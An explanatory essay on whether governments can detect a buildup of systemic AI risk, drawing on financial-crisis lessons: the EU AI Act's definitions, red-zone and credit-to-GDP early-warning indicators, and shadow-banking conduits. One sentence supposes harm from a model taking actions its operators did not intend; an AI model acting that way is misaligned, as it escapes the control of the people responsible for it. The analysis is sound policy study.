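# Can governments detect the buildup of systemic AI risk before it materializes?

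## What does it mean for risk to build up in a system?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, rather than a single firm or component. The idea comes from banking, where failures tend to cluster. It became central to policy after the financial crisis of 2007–09, when governments concluded that their supervisors had watched individual banks but overlooked dangers growing across all of them, and set up new bodies to look for such dangers early. Legislators have since applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), notably in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A system can grow more fragile for years while little visible harm occurs, a problem long familiar in finance. That period is the buildup, and a government that wants to prevent the harm has to detect the danger during it.

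*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the "risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as distinct from breakdowns in its parts. It can be recognised when most or all of the parts move together, as when many banks fail at once or the prices of many securities drop on the same day. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the founding law of the European Systemic Risk Board, defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy, meaning production, jobs and trade outside finance. A crash that hurt only traders could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

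Neither definition contains a threshold. A commentator for the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, considered Kaufman and Scott's wording probably the best to date but found "breakdown" vague. It is unclear, for example, whether the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, put the financial system at risk of breakdown. Unless people agree on what counts as a crisis, nobody can establish whether a warning was correct or a false alarm.

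### Buildup, trigger and spread

A hypothetical bank has 100 million euros of home loans. Its owners have put in 10 million of their own money (the bank's capital), and it has borrowed the other 90 million, mostly from savers who rarely withdraw. Over the next four years, house prices rise, nearly every customer pays, and the bank grows to 250 million in loans. Its capital is still only 10 million, so it has borrowed the other 240 million, much of it in loans that it must renew every night.

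The bank's leverage, here its assets divided by its capital, has gone from 10 to 25. A 4 percent loss on its loans would now wipe out the owners' money, whereas it once took a 10 percent loss. The bank has also come to depend on overnight borrowing to fund loans that last for decades. Risk has built up in the bank, even though neither change has caused any losses yet and profits are probably at a record.

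Then a large local employer closes and the bank loses 3 percent of its loans, or 7.5 million. This is the trigger, the event that turns accumulated weakness into harm. The bank is still solvent on paper, with 2.5 million of capital, but its overnight lenders cannot tell how many more customers will stop paying, and the next morning they ask for 100 million back. To repay them, the bank has to sell loans quickly at a discount of about 3 percent. It loses about 3 million more and now owes more than it owns. Four years earlier, the same 3 percent loss would have cost the bank 3 million of its 10 million in capital, and the savers would probably have stayed.

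Bernanke (2013), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, distinguished triggers from vulnerabilities, the existing features of a system that amplify a shock. He identified losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) as a prominent trigger of the 2007–09 financial crisis. The vulnerabilities he listed included leverage, interconnectedness, complexity and the funding of long-term assets with short-term debt. He offered the distinction in response to doubt about whether anyone can reliably identify systemic risks in advance. It makes the task more modest, because an overseer who cannot predict a trigger may still be able to measure a vulnerability such as leverage.

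Kaufman and Scott found three accounts in the literature of how trouble spreads from one bank to many. In the first, a shock such as a deep recession is so large that it hits nearly every bank at the same time. In the second, losses spread through direct debts. Bank B, which had lent to the failed bank, loses more than its own capital and defaults on Bank C. In the third, a common shock, the banks need not have dealt with each other. Lenders learn that the failed bank held home loans, look for other banks with similar loans, and withdraw before they have finished checking, because checking takes time and they may lose their money if they wait. Thin capital makes all three worse, because a highly leveraged bank fails after a smaller loss and passes more of that loss on.

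Kaufman and Scott's evidence on US banks suggests that banks fail together more because of common shocks than because one failure causes the next. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the country, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits with it or had lent to it. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, so no chain of failures could start. Staff of the House Banking Committee calculated that if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent. When trouble did spread between banks, it spread almost exclusively to those with similar exposures. These findings predate the 2008 crisis and cover only banks, so they are limited evidence about the wider financial system. But they suggest that a map of who owes money to whom would miss much of the risk.

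### Supervising a firm and supervising a system

A supervisor who inspects banks one at a time can do the job well and still miss an exposure they share. Suppose ten banks hold the same kind of mortgage bond, and each has a prudent plan to sell if the price dips. Every plan passes inspection, but if all ten banks sell in the same week, they drive the price down and ruin one another. Assuming that a plan is safe for all ten banks because it is prudent for one is what economists call a fallacy of composition.

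*Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, provides the standard comparison of microprudential and macroprudential supervision. Microprudential supervision concerns the soundness of each firm, while macroprudential supervision concerns the system as a whole, including the exposures that firms share. As Borio put it elsewhere, the immediate aim of macroprudential supervision is to limit the risk of system-wide distress, and its ultimate aim is to limit the cost to the real economy. He traces crises to distorted perceptions of risk rather than to rare combinations of bad events. If he is right, the distortion exists before a crisis and can be detected then.

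In the preamble to the 2010 regulation, the European Union admitted that financial supervision had failed to anticipate harmful developments across the system and to stop excessive risks from accumulating. Several authorities had each analysed part of the system, and no mechanism ensured that their warnings led to action. The regulation also defines the system broadly. Any type of intermediary, market or infrastructure may matter to some degree, including shadow banking, the bank-like lending and borrowing that happens outside regulated banks.

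Each kind of supervision depends on the other. The European legislators cited a report in which a group led by Jacques de Larosière argued that system-wide oversight is pointless unless it can change how supervisors treat individual firms. In the example of the ten banks, someone has to notice that they all hold the same bond, and someone with authority over each bank has to make it hold more capital or fewer bonds.

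### What counts as systemic AI risk

The AI Act is the most prominent attempt to write systemic AI risk into law, and it defines that risk in terms of individual models. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, tie systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time (usually called frontier AI). The risk must be specific to those capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to the businesses and products that build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is above a set amount. The European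 Union left this definition unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, start from finance and arrive somewhere else. Comparing definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they extract four criteria:

- the scale and scope of the expected damage;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals;
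- the possibility that the damage is irreversible;
- complexity, above all connections that let a failure cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

They then name four levels at which such risk can appear. At the level of a single model, hundreds of applications depend on one system and inherit its faults, so a biased language model distorts both hiring and lending. At the level of several models, systems with similar training data or designs fail in the same way at the same time, as when different firms' trading models all sell at once. The level of model and platform covers feedback between an AI system and a large online service. Their example is the chatbot Grok, which produced large numbers of non-consensual intimate images on the social network X. The level of model and institution covers AI inside courts, police forces or banks. For instance, a predictive policing system can entrench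 old biases in decisions about where to send officers.

Hacker and colleagues therefore object to the AI Act. They argue that it locates systemic risk in the properties of a component, while decades of research on systemic risk have dealt with interactions. As a result, a model can drop out of the Act's category when newer models overtake it, even though its users and dangers are the same as before. The Act's approach also has trouble with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. These can do damage across a society, but they are hardly specific to the most advanced models, since they tend to become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues would separate the question of what systemic risk is from the question of which developers should carry extra duties, which the Act treats as one. A legislator may have good reasons to put those duties on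 a few large developers, but they are reasons of convenience and have no bearing on where risk can arise.

The objection holds for the definition itself but less well for the Act as a whole. *Recital 110* of the preamble (European Commission) mentions the effects of interaction and tool use, models that train other models, and single events that set off chain reactions. It links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. However, recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own.

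The alternative also has a weakness for early detection. All four levels describe AI in use, and the single-model level assumes wide adoption, so the scheme does not cover a dangerous unreleased model until somebody adopts it. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

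### Three kinds of buildup in AI

Dangerous capabilities can build up inside AI developers while outsiders see little of it. A company may train a model that is better than its predecessors at finding software flaws or helping to design a weapon, and for some time only its own staff know. They may already be relying on it, since internal deployment (a developer's use of a model in its own work) requires no release. AI systems can also speed up AI development, which is called AI research acceleration, and the effect can compound if each model helps build its successor. Harm could then follow from a release, a theft of the model, or an action by the model that its operators did not intend. The usual way to look for this buildup is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do.

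Wide dependence on the same models is closer to the banking example. A hospital, a bank and a software company may each have good reasons to build on the same model, but this gives them a common point of failure. An outage, a faulty update or a newly discovered security hole would then hit all of them at once, much as a fall in house prices hits every bank with home loans. Financial authorities judge an institution's systemic importance by its size, how easily others could replace it and its links to the rest of the system. These criteria also make sense for an AI model.

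Such models need not be at the frontier. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, separates risks from reach from risks of frontier capability. It argues that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes but that its harms are almost certainly occurring already, while experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic harms of frontier models are. This judgement is based mainly on the slow influence of biased answers and leaves aside critical uses such as healthcare and infrastructure. The study also defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, which would not measure a hospital's reliance on one.

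Risk can also build up as misuse becomes easier. Recital 110 refers to lower barriers to entry for weapons development and to AI that helps attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. The number of people who could do serious harm if they chose to grows as prices fall, instructions circulate, and developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run and which developers cannot recall. That number does not appear in any company's accounts. There may be no single trigger, only a rising number of attacks, in which case the harm itself is the first clear sign of the buildup.

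One kind of buildup can turn into another. For example, a capability that first appears in a company's unreleased model may later reach the public in a cheap open-weight model, and the same measurement will not track it in both places.

### Noticing, interpreting and acting

Detection is only part of what a government needs. The duties that the European Union gave its Systemic Risk Board fall into three tasks: collecting and analysing information, identifying and ranking risks, and issuing and following up on warnings and recommendations. Each task can fail while the others succeed.

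Noticing a buildup means having the relevant measurement in time. For banks, that might be an early-warning indicator, a figure such as credit growth that tends to rise before a crisis. A data gap exists when nobody collects the information, or when it reaches overseers too late or in a form they cannot use. Interpreting the measurement means deciding whether it signals danger. Anyone who read the invented bank's accounts could see its growth from 100 to 250 million, and could reasonably have taken it for success. Overseers will raise many false alarms if they warn about every bank that grows this way, but they will miss crises if they wait until they are certain.

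Acting requires legal powers, staff, money and the willingness to impose costs on firms that have so far harmed nobody. The Systemic Risk Board depends on others for most of this. It makes recommendations to governments and supervisors, who must act or explain why they have not, and it needs a two-thirds majority to make a warning public. In AI, the tasks may fall to different organisations. A developer's staff may be the first to notice that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems, while the specialists who could judge what that means for hospitals or power grids may work elsewhere. The government that could order a delay may not have heard from either group.

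## Could the 2008 crisis have been predicted from the data that existed?

The people who ran the American response to the crisis have tended to deny that anyone could have foreseen it. Hank Paulson, the Treasury secretary in 2008, believes that such crises are "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity when they hit". Tim Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote in 2014 that they "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted", and the economist Gary Gorton takes the same view. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) collected these statements in *Predictable Financial Crises* to dispute them. They also count Bernanke among the sceptics, which seems unfair, because the remark they cite only compares the crisis to an old-fashioned bank run, and his distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities suggests he was not a sceptic.

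Some theory and early evidence support the sceptics. In certain economic models, bank runs are self-fulfilling because depositors withdraw when they expect others to, and that expectation can change overnight for reasons that appear in no statistics. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart found in 1999 that economies were often weak before a crisis, but that this weakness was of little use for prediction.

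Economists in an older tradition, which goes back to Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger in the 1970s, see crises as the usual end of a credit boom. After several good years, lenders and investors expect more, and lenders lend too much against assets whose prices are rising. When those expectations prove wrong, borrowers default and lending collapses. In 2002, five years before the global financial crisis began, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published a test of this idea on data from 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. They found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises.

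A government that believes financial crises are unpredictable will prepare to respond to them but leave the boom alone. If it instead accepts Minsky's view that crises build up during booms, it has a reason to restrain lending while everybody is making money.

### The red zone

Greenwood and colleagues assembled data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They used the list of banking crises compiled by Baron, Verner and Xiong, who count a crisis when either bank shares fall more than 30 percent from their peak and banks fail widely, or short-term lenders and depositors withdraw their money in a panic. By this definition, the sample contains 50 crises, and the chance that one begins in a given country in a given year is about 4 percent.

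Credit growth alone was a weak predictor of crises. When private debt relative to GDP had grown by one standard deviation more than average over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was only 5.3 percentage points higher. Judging only from that result, Paulson and Geithner would have been roughly right. Fast growth in credit and asset prices at the same time, which Greenwood and colleagues call the red zone, was a better predictor.

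A country is in the business red zone if the debt of its nonfinancial companies and its share prices have both risen sharply over the past three years. Debt as a share of GDP must have grown by more than in four-fifths of the country-years in the sample (a country-year is one country in one year, such as Spain in 2005), which means by more than about 9 percentage points. Share prices must have risen by more than in two-thirds of country-years, which means by more than about 30 percent after inflation. The household red zone applies the same tests to household debt and house prices, with thresholds of about 7.6 percentage points and 13.5 percent.

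A crisis began within three years of 45 percent of business red-zone years and 37 percent of household ones, compared with about 7 percent of normal years, when neither credit nor prices had grown fast. Only 19 country-years were in both red zones, including Japan in 1988 and Iceland in 2006, and a crisis followed 15 of them. Of the 50 crises, 32 (64 percent) came within three years of a red zone of either kind. Greenwood said in Harvard Magazine's *Predicting Financial Crises* (2021) that finding the pattern doesn't require "fancy analysis."

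The damage is slow to appear. In the sample, no economy shrank by 2 percent or more in the first year after a business red zone, but within four years 40 percent had. This is a country-scale version of the buildup at the hypothetical bank in the previous section.

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Booms tend to coincide across countries, so Greenwood and colleagues also made estimates that include the share of all countries in a red zone at the time. These estimates put the probability of an American crisis within three years at 31 percent in 2002 and 51 percent in 2006.

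Economists who know about 2008 can always find an indicator that fits it, so Greenwood and colleagues checked whether their results depended on hindsight. When they ended the data in 2000, the business result barely changed and the household result became stronger. When they set each year's thresholds using only earlier data, being in the business red zone added 34 percentage points to the probability of a crisis instead of 38, and being in the household red zone added 24 instead of 30.

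The 45 percent figure is much rougher than it looks. Red-zone years come in streaks, so Denmark's three business red-zone years from 2005 to 2007 count as three correct warnings of a single crisis. The 34 correct business warnings concern only about 20 separate crises, several of which belong to the same global episode. Also, nobody was calculating a red zone in 2005. The list of crises dates from 2021, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described the database that supplied most of the debt figures in 2018. An American official in 2005 could have looked up the country's mortgage debt and house prices and read Borio and Lowe, but had no estimate of the odds of a crisis.

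### False alarms and missed crises

Historically, when a country was in the business red zone, a crisis began within one year in 13% of cases, within two years in 27% and within three years in 45%. The other 55% were false alarms. In the household red zone, a crisis began within three years in 37% of cases, and the other 63% were false alarms.

The first year is probably the hardest for whoever gave the warning. By its end, 87 of the 100 business warnings look mistaken, although 32 of those 87 will still come true. Banks in all 87 countries can point to good profits and a growing economy and ask why they should hold back.

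An overseer who sets stricter thresholds will get fewer false alarms but miss more crises. To show the effect of looser thresholds, Greenwood and colleagues defined a yellow zone, which requires credit growth in the top two-fifths of the sample and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Warning | Country-years with a warning | Crisis within three years | Share of crises that followed a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
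| Both red zones at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 16% |
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 40% |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 48% |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 64% |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 82% |

A government that acted only when both red zones were reached would nearly always be right, but it would miss five in six crises. If it acted on the yellow zone instead, it would miss fewer than one in five, but it would be on alert in four years out of ten, and four-fifths of its warnings would be wrong. Nine crises occurred without even a yellow zone. Seven of these came soon after an earlier crisis, as in Japan in 1997 and 2001, so an indicator of booms was not suited to detecting them.

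The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs, so no statistic can settle it. Greenwood and colleagues assume that a crisis costs 150 percent of one year's GDP in total, since output usually never returns to its earlier path. They then consider a forceful measure, such as a large rise in the capital that banks must hold. Suppose it makes a coming crisis 30 percent less severe but lowers GDP by 1 percent for two years if no crisis was coming. A justified intervention then saves 45 percent of a year's GDP and a needless one loses 2 percent, so the gain from one success equals the losses from about 22 false alarms.

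On these assumptions, they calculate that a government should choose a threshold loose enough to catch 68 percent of crises, even though more than two-thirds of the warnings would be false. Acting on either red zone comes close to this. Never acting would make sense only if the same measure reduced the severity of a crisis by about 2 percent or less, which they consider hardly plausible. They also favor mild steps in the yellow zone and stronger ones in the red.

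The 30 percent figure is the weak point, because Greenwood and colleagues concede that economists lack rigorous estimates of what such measures achieve. They also suggest that false alarms may do little economic harm, because growth was close to normal in countries that left the red zone without a crisis. But that growth figure mainly describes economies that escaped a crisis, and it does not isolate the cost of restraining credit unnecessarily. Still, the gap between 30 percent and 2 percent leaves a lot of room for error, and the case against doing nothing seems sound for measures of this size, though it would not hold for a measure that cost ten times as much.

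### The credit-to-GDP gap

Bank regulators settled on a simpler indicator. After the crisis, the committee that sets international standards for banks introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use up when losses arrive. National authorities decide how large it should be. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives them a common starting point, the credit-to-GDP gap:

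gap = (credit ÷ GDP × 100) − trend

Credit here means all the debt of households and nonfinancial companies, whoever lent the money. The committee chose this broad definition because banks can suffer from a boom they did not finance, and because a narrow one would encourage lending to move outside the banks. It left out lending between financial firms, although it acknowledged that rapid growth in such lending can also create systemic risk.

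The trend is an estimate of the country's normal level of debt. It comes from a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical method that fits a line to a series by balancing closeness to the data against smoothness. The committee set the smoothing parameter very high, at 400,000, so the line bends slowly. It also required a one-sided version of the filter, which uses only the data available at each date.

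The European Systemic Risk Board's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) gives a formula for converting the gap into a suggested buffer. The buffer is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less. When the gap is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments weighted by risk. In between, the buffer percentage is 0.3125 × gap − 0.625, so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 percent.

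The committee's figures for Britain allow a rough test. In the third quarter of 2004, credit stood at 125.4 percent of GDP, 2.8 points above its trend of 122.6, which gives a buffer of only 0.25 percent. Two years later the gap reached 10 points, enough for the maximum buffer. But authorities may have to give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, so a full buffer announced then might not have taken effect until the third quarter of 2007, when depositors were queuing outside Northern Rock. The indicator signalled a problem three years before the run, but after allowing for the notice period, it gave almost no warning that the problem was large.

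The gap was larger in the United States, averaging more than 7 points in each of the five years before the crisis and 11.5 points in the last.

The committee preferred the gap to several other indicators. Bank losses are low in all good times, so they do not distinguish a dangerous boom from a healthy one. Property and share prices are useful during the boom, but they tend to fall back towards their trend well before banks get into trouble. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, economists at the BIS, found that the gap was the best guide for when to build up the buffer. For deciding when to release it, they preferred measures such as credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay), which react as soon as banks are in distress.

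The thresholds depend heavily on hindsight. The committee wanted a rule that would have filled the buffer before the American crisis, and it set the upper threshold at 10 points to achieve this, so the rule's good performance in 2007 is weak evidence that it works. The Systemic Risk Board calls the step from gap to buffer an "ad hoc methodology", though it also considers the gap the best single indicator for the EU as a whole. The evidence for the gap itself is stronger than the evidence for the thresholds, because Borio and Lowe had shown its predictive value in 2002, before the crisis.

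The way the gap is calculated can also mislead. The gap widens when GDP falls, even without new borrowing. Britain's gap reached 23.8 points in early 2009, long after the boom had ended. An authority that followed it mechanically would have kept the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it. The trend also rises during a long boom, so excessive debt gradually comes to look normal. Britain's estimated trend rose from 110 percent of GDP in 1999 to 141 percent in 2008.

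Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, replied to the critics, who had also questioned whether the gap works in emerging economies. They accepted that many criticisms had merit but thought some mistook the buffer's main purpose, which is to ensure that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Slowing the boom would be a welcome side effect.

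Regulators still use the credit-to-GDP gap but expect less of it. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current guideline, authorities should use it as a starting point for their own judgement, since it "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". The guideline also lets them require some buffer in ordinary times, before any indicator has moved, so that banks have capital to draw on after a sudden shock. This requires no forecast and is a sensible hedge against crises that the indicators miss.

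### Which countries would be hit?

If the crisis could have been predicted from the data, the data should at least have shown which countries were most at risk. Rose and Spiegel tested this on 107 countries in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009). They inferred how badly each country suffered from the 2008 changes in its GDP, stock market, exchange rate and credit rating. They then looked for an explanation among more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices and foreign reserves.

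The only cause that robustly predicted the crisis's severity was how far share prices had risen beforehand. Neither the rise in house prices nor the quality of regulation did so. Rose and Spiegel considered this an easy test because they already knew when the crisis had happened. A real early-warning system would also have to predict the date, and they concluded that building one would be hard.

In a companion paper with the same title, Rose and Spiegel found no strong evidence that the countries with the closest ties to the United States suffered most. Countries that held many American assets or traded heavily with the United States did about as well as the rest, and perhaps slightly better. Rose and Spiegel's later update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, found that richer countries seemed to fare worse and countries with current account surpluses better, but again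 few indicators were reliable.

These results conflict less with the red-zone study than they seem to. Greenwood and colleagues compare years of high and low risk over six decades. Rose and Spiegel compare countries within a single year, when risk was high in much of the world, and their first paper leaves out how trouble spreads between countries.

Domestic figures alone would have given the German authorities no cause for concern. Germany had no credit boom, and its credit-to-GDP gap in the year before the crisis was about −11 points, far from the level that signals danger. Its banks got into trouble anyway, through their exposures abroad. The red-zone estimate for Germany in 2007 was 37 percent, but only because about a third of all the countries in the sample were in a red zone at the time.

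### The warnings before 2008

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, was among those who warned of the danger before the crisis. In August 2005 he told a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that modern finance rewarded managers for taking risks that seldom go wrong but do great damage when they do. He doubted that banks could keep money flowing in a crisis and thought they might stop lending to each other, but he didn't predict when this would happen. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the meeting that he found the argument largely misguided.

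The BIS had been uneasy for longer. Besides publishing Borio and Lowe's research, it raised the growth of debt several times in its annual reports. Its June 2007 report, published weeks before money markets seized up, noted that virtually nobody had foreseen the Great Depression, which had followed a period of exuberant growth with low inflation.

Rajan's own institution, the IMF, made little use of his warning. A 2011 study by its Independent Evaluation Office found that from 2004 to 2007 the Fund had remained optimistic in tone and had even praised American and British financial practices that later contributed to the crisis. The evaluators blamed groupthink and a general belief that large advanced economies would not have a major crisis. Staff had little incentive to voice contrary views, and those who studied economies worked too separately from those who studied financial markets. Many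 were also reluctant to challenge the authorities of rich countries, who had many economists and better data on their own banks. More data would have helped with this reluctance, but hardly with the other problems.

### Fragility without a date

Anyone who looked at American household debt and house prices in 2005 could have known that the country was fragile, but not when a crisis would come. The household red zone began in 2002 and the crisis came in 2007. The red-zone study counts a warning as correct only if a crisis follows within three years, so the American warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms. An official who had acted on them would have seemed wrong for several years. Such an official could now cite odds based on 50 past crises, but overseers of AI have no comparable history to draw on.

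The path of the crisis was even harder to foresee. Aggregate debt figures don't show which lenders depend on overnight funding or who would stop providing it first, and much of that funding ran through nonbanks on which supervisors had poor data. Nobody could have predicted from the credit-to-GDP gap that the trouble would spread from American mortgages to German banks. The 2005 figures could have justified requiring banks to hold more capital, because that precaution did not depend on knowing where the losses would start.

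## What could regulators not see in shadow banking?

German banks took on American mortgage risk partly through vehicles that barely affected their capital requirements. IKB, a bank in Düsseldorf, ran one called Rhineland Funding, which at the start of 2007 owed investors $16.7 billion and held mostly bundles of American debt. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, counted 301 such vehicles, which together had $1.24 trillion of short-term debt. German firms backed $204 billion of it.

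The vehicles were part of shadow banking. Because ordinary banks are prone to runs, the government insures their deposits and the central bank lends to them in an emergency. In return, they must hold capital and submit to inspection. Shadow banking divides a bank's work among several firms. A commentary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes a chain of balance sheets, in place of a single bank, connecting a household with a mortgage to a saver with shares in a money market fund. Most firms in the chain lacked a bank's safety net and did not have to follow its rules.

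### From the saver to the borrower

*Shadow Banking*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes how money market funds took the place of bank deposits. Federal rules capped the interest banks could pay, and as inflation rose, investment firms offered savers more. Savers could buy shares in a fund at a stable price, cash them in on any day, and eventually write cheques against some accounts. Regulators restricted what the funds could buy but did not require them to hold capital. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Commission that the arrangement was "kind of a free ride".

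The funds needed safe short-term investments, such as commercial paper, which is company debt due within nine months and often within days. After the railway company Penn Central defaulted on its commercial paper in 1970, other issuers arranged standby credit lines with large banks to reassure investors. The commercial paper market therefore came to depend on banks in an emergency, even as it took business from them.

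The funds also lent through repo, a short-term loan secured by securities. Suppose an investment bank sells a fund $100 million of bonds for $98 million and agrees to buy them back the next morning for slightly more. The $2 million difference, called the haircut, protects the fund if the bonds lose value. If the fund's managers become nervous and offer only $90 million against the same bonds, the bank must find another $8 million by the next day. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission finding that, by one measure, the five largest American investment banks had leverage as high as 40 by 2007, or $40 of assets for every $1 of capital. At that level, a 2.5 percent fall in asset values wipes out a firm's capital. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised these firms mainly to protect their customers and historically paid little attention to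 whether the firms themselves were sound.

The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps through its financial products unit. The seller of such a swap receives a regular fee and pays out if a bond defaults. Although the swaps resembled insurance, the law barred state insurance regulators from regulating them, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported from the Commission's findings. The contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as security if the bonds lost value or its own credit rating fell. If AIG had covered $1 billion of mortgage bonds and their price dropped by a tenth, it might have owed $100 million at once, even if every homeowner was still paying. A bank that had bought the protection could regard its bonds as safe only as long as AIG had the cash.

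Kohlhagen (2010), defending the derivatives market, estimates that AIG sold $80 billion of this protection on mortgage bonds between March 2005 and autumn 2006. Kohlhagen denies that the swaps caused the crisis but accepts that they delayed it by letting the market for the bonds keep growing. This defence is odd because such a delay prolongs the buildup.

### How a bank kept the risk and reported less of it

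Acharya and colleagues studied vehicles called conduits. A conduit typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and financed them with commercial paper due within 30 days. When one batch of paper fell due, the conduit sold another to repay it.

Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital and $50 billion of loans. To keep the example simple, its regulator counts every asset in full and requires capital of at least 8 percent of the total. The bank wants to invest in $10 billion of mortgage bonds. If it borrows the money and buys them itself, its capital ratio will drop from 10 percent to 8.3 percent, close to the minimum.

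Instead of buying the bonds itself, the bank sets up a conduit to buy them. Money market funds buy the conduit's short-term debt, and the bank promises to repay the funds if the conduit cannot find new lenders. Under an American rule of July 2004, a bank had to count only a tenth of the amount covered by such a promise. The $10 billion of bonds therefore adds $1 billion to the bank's assets for regulatory purposes, and the bank reports a ratio of 9.8 percent.

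Then mortgage defaults rise and the bonds fall to 94 cents on the dollar. The funds can avoid any loss by not buying new paper, and within 30 days they have all stopped buying it. The bank has to find $10 billion to pay for bonds worth $9.4 billion. It loses $600 million and takes the bonds onto its own books.

| Position of the bank | Capital ($bn) | Assets counted ($bn) | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
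| Before the investment | 5.0 | 50.0 | 10.0% |
| With the bonds on its own books | 5.0 | 60.0 | 8.3% |
| With the bonds in the conduit | 5.0 | 51.0 | 9.8% |
| After the funds withdraw | 4.4 | 59.4 | 7.4% |

The bank is now below the legal minimum, though its own customers have all kept paying. Its exposure to the bonds was the same in the second and third rows.

The wording of the promise made this possible. Banks called it a liquidity guarantee, which in principle covers a shortage of buyers but not bad assets, so the bank owed nothing if the conduit's assets were already in default. But the contracts defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. 30-day paper nearly always fell due before those measures changed, so the bank bore the credit risk too.

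Banks used a separate method to keep conduits out of their published accounts. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after it went bankrupt in 2001, American accounting standard-setters moved to put conduits on banks' balance sheets. Banks responded by selling outsiders a note that absorbed the conduit's expected loss, calculated from past default rates, which were low. These notes equaled about 0.1 percent of a conduit's assets, so the bank in the example would pass on $10 million of risk and keep the rest. In response to the new standard, Citigroup restructured two conduits with about $93 billion of paper and left less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

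At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits owed $92.7 billion, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $90.9 billion. Conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro owed $68.6 billion, more than twice that bank's core capital of $31.2 billion. On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The market for conduits' paper shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

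Nearly all the investors got their money back. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of the defaulted paper carried a liquidity guarantee. They put the banks' losses at between $68 billion and $204 billion. That range depends on their assumption that the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value, but the evidence on who bore the losses is solid.

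### Why risk collects outside the rules

The capital rule made conduits attractive to banks. If the conduit in the example earns 0.3 percent more on its bonds than it pays on its paper, the profit is $30 million a year. If the bank held the bonds on its own books, it would need $800 million of capital against them and would earn a return of less than 4 percent on that capital. With the conduit, the bank needs only $80 million of capital, so the same profit is a return of 37.5 percent. This is regulatory arbitrage, which Kay describes in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation* as transferring assets between risk categories while preserving their essential economic character.

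Acharya and colleagues tested whether regulatory arbitrage was the motive for sponsoring conduits, using 126 large American and European banks. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets had more conduit paper with liquidity guarantees. The pattern disappeared for full credit guarantees, which exposed a bank to almost identical risks but did not reduce its capital requirements. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but together with the comparison of guarantees they are strong evidence that arbitrage was the motive.

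Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that nearly every effective financial rule creates a boundary problem. The rule lowers profits inside the regulatory perimeter, the line between what it covers and what it does not, so business moves to firms just outside. Regulated firms open affiliates there to keep that business.

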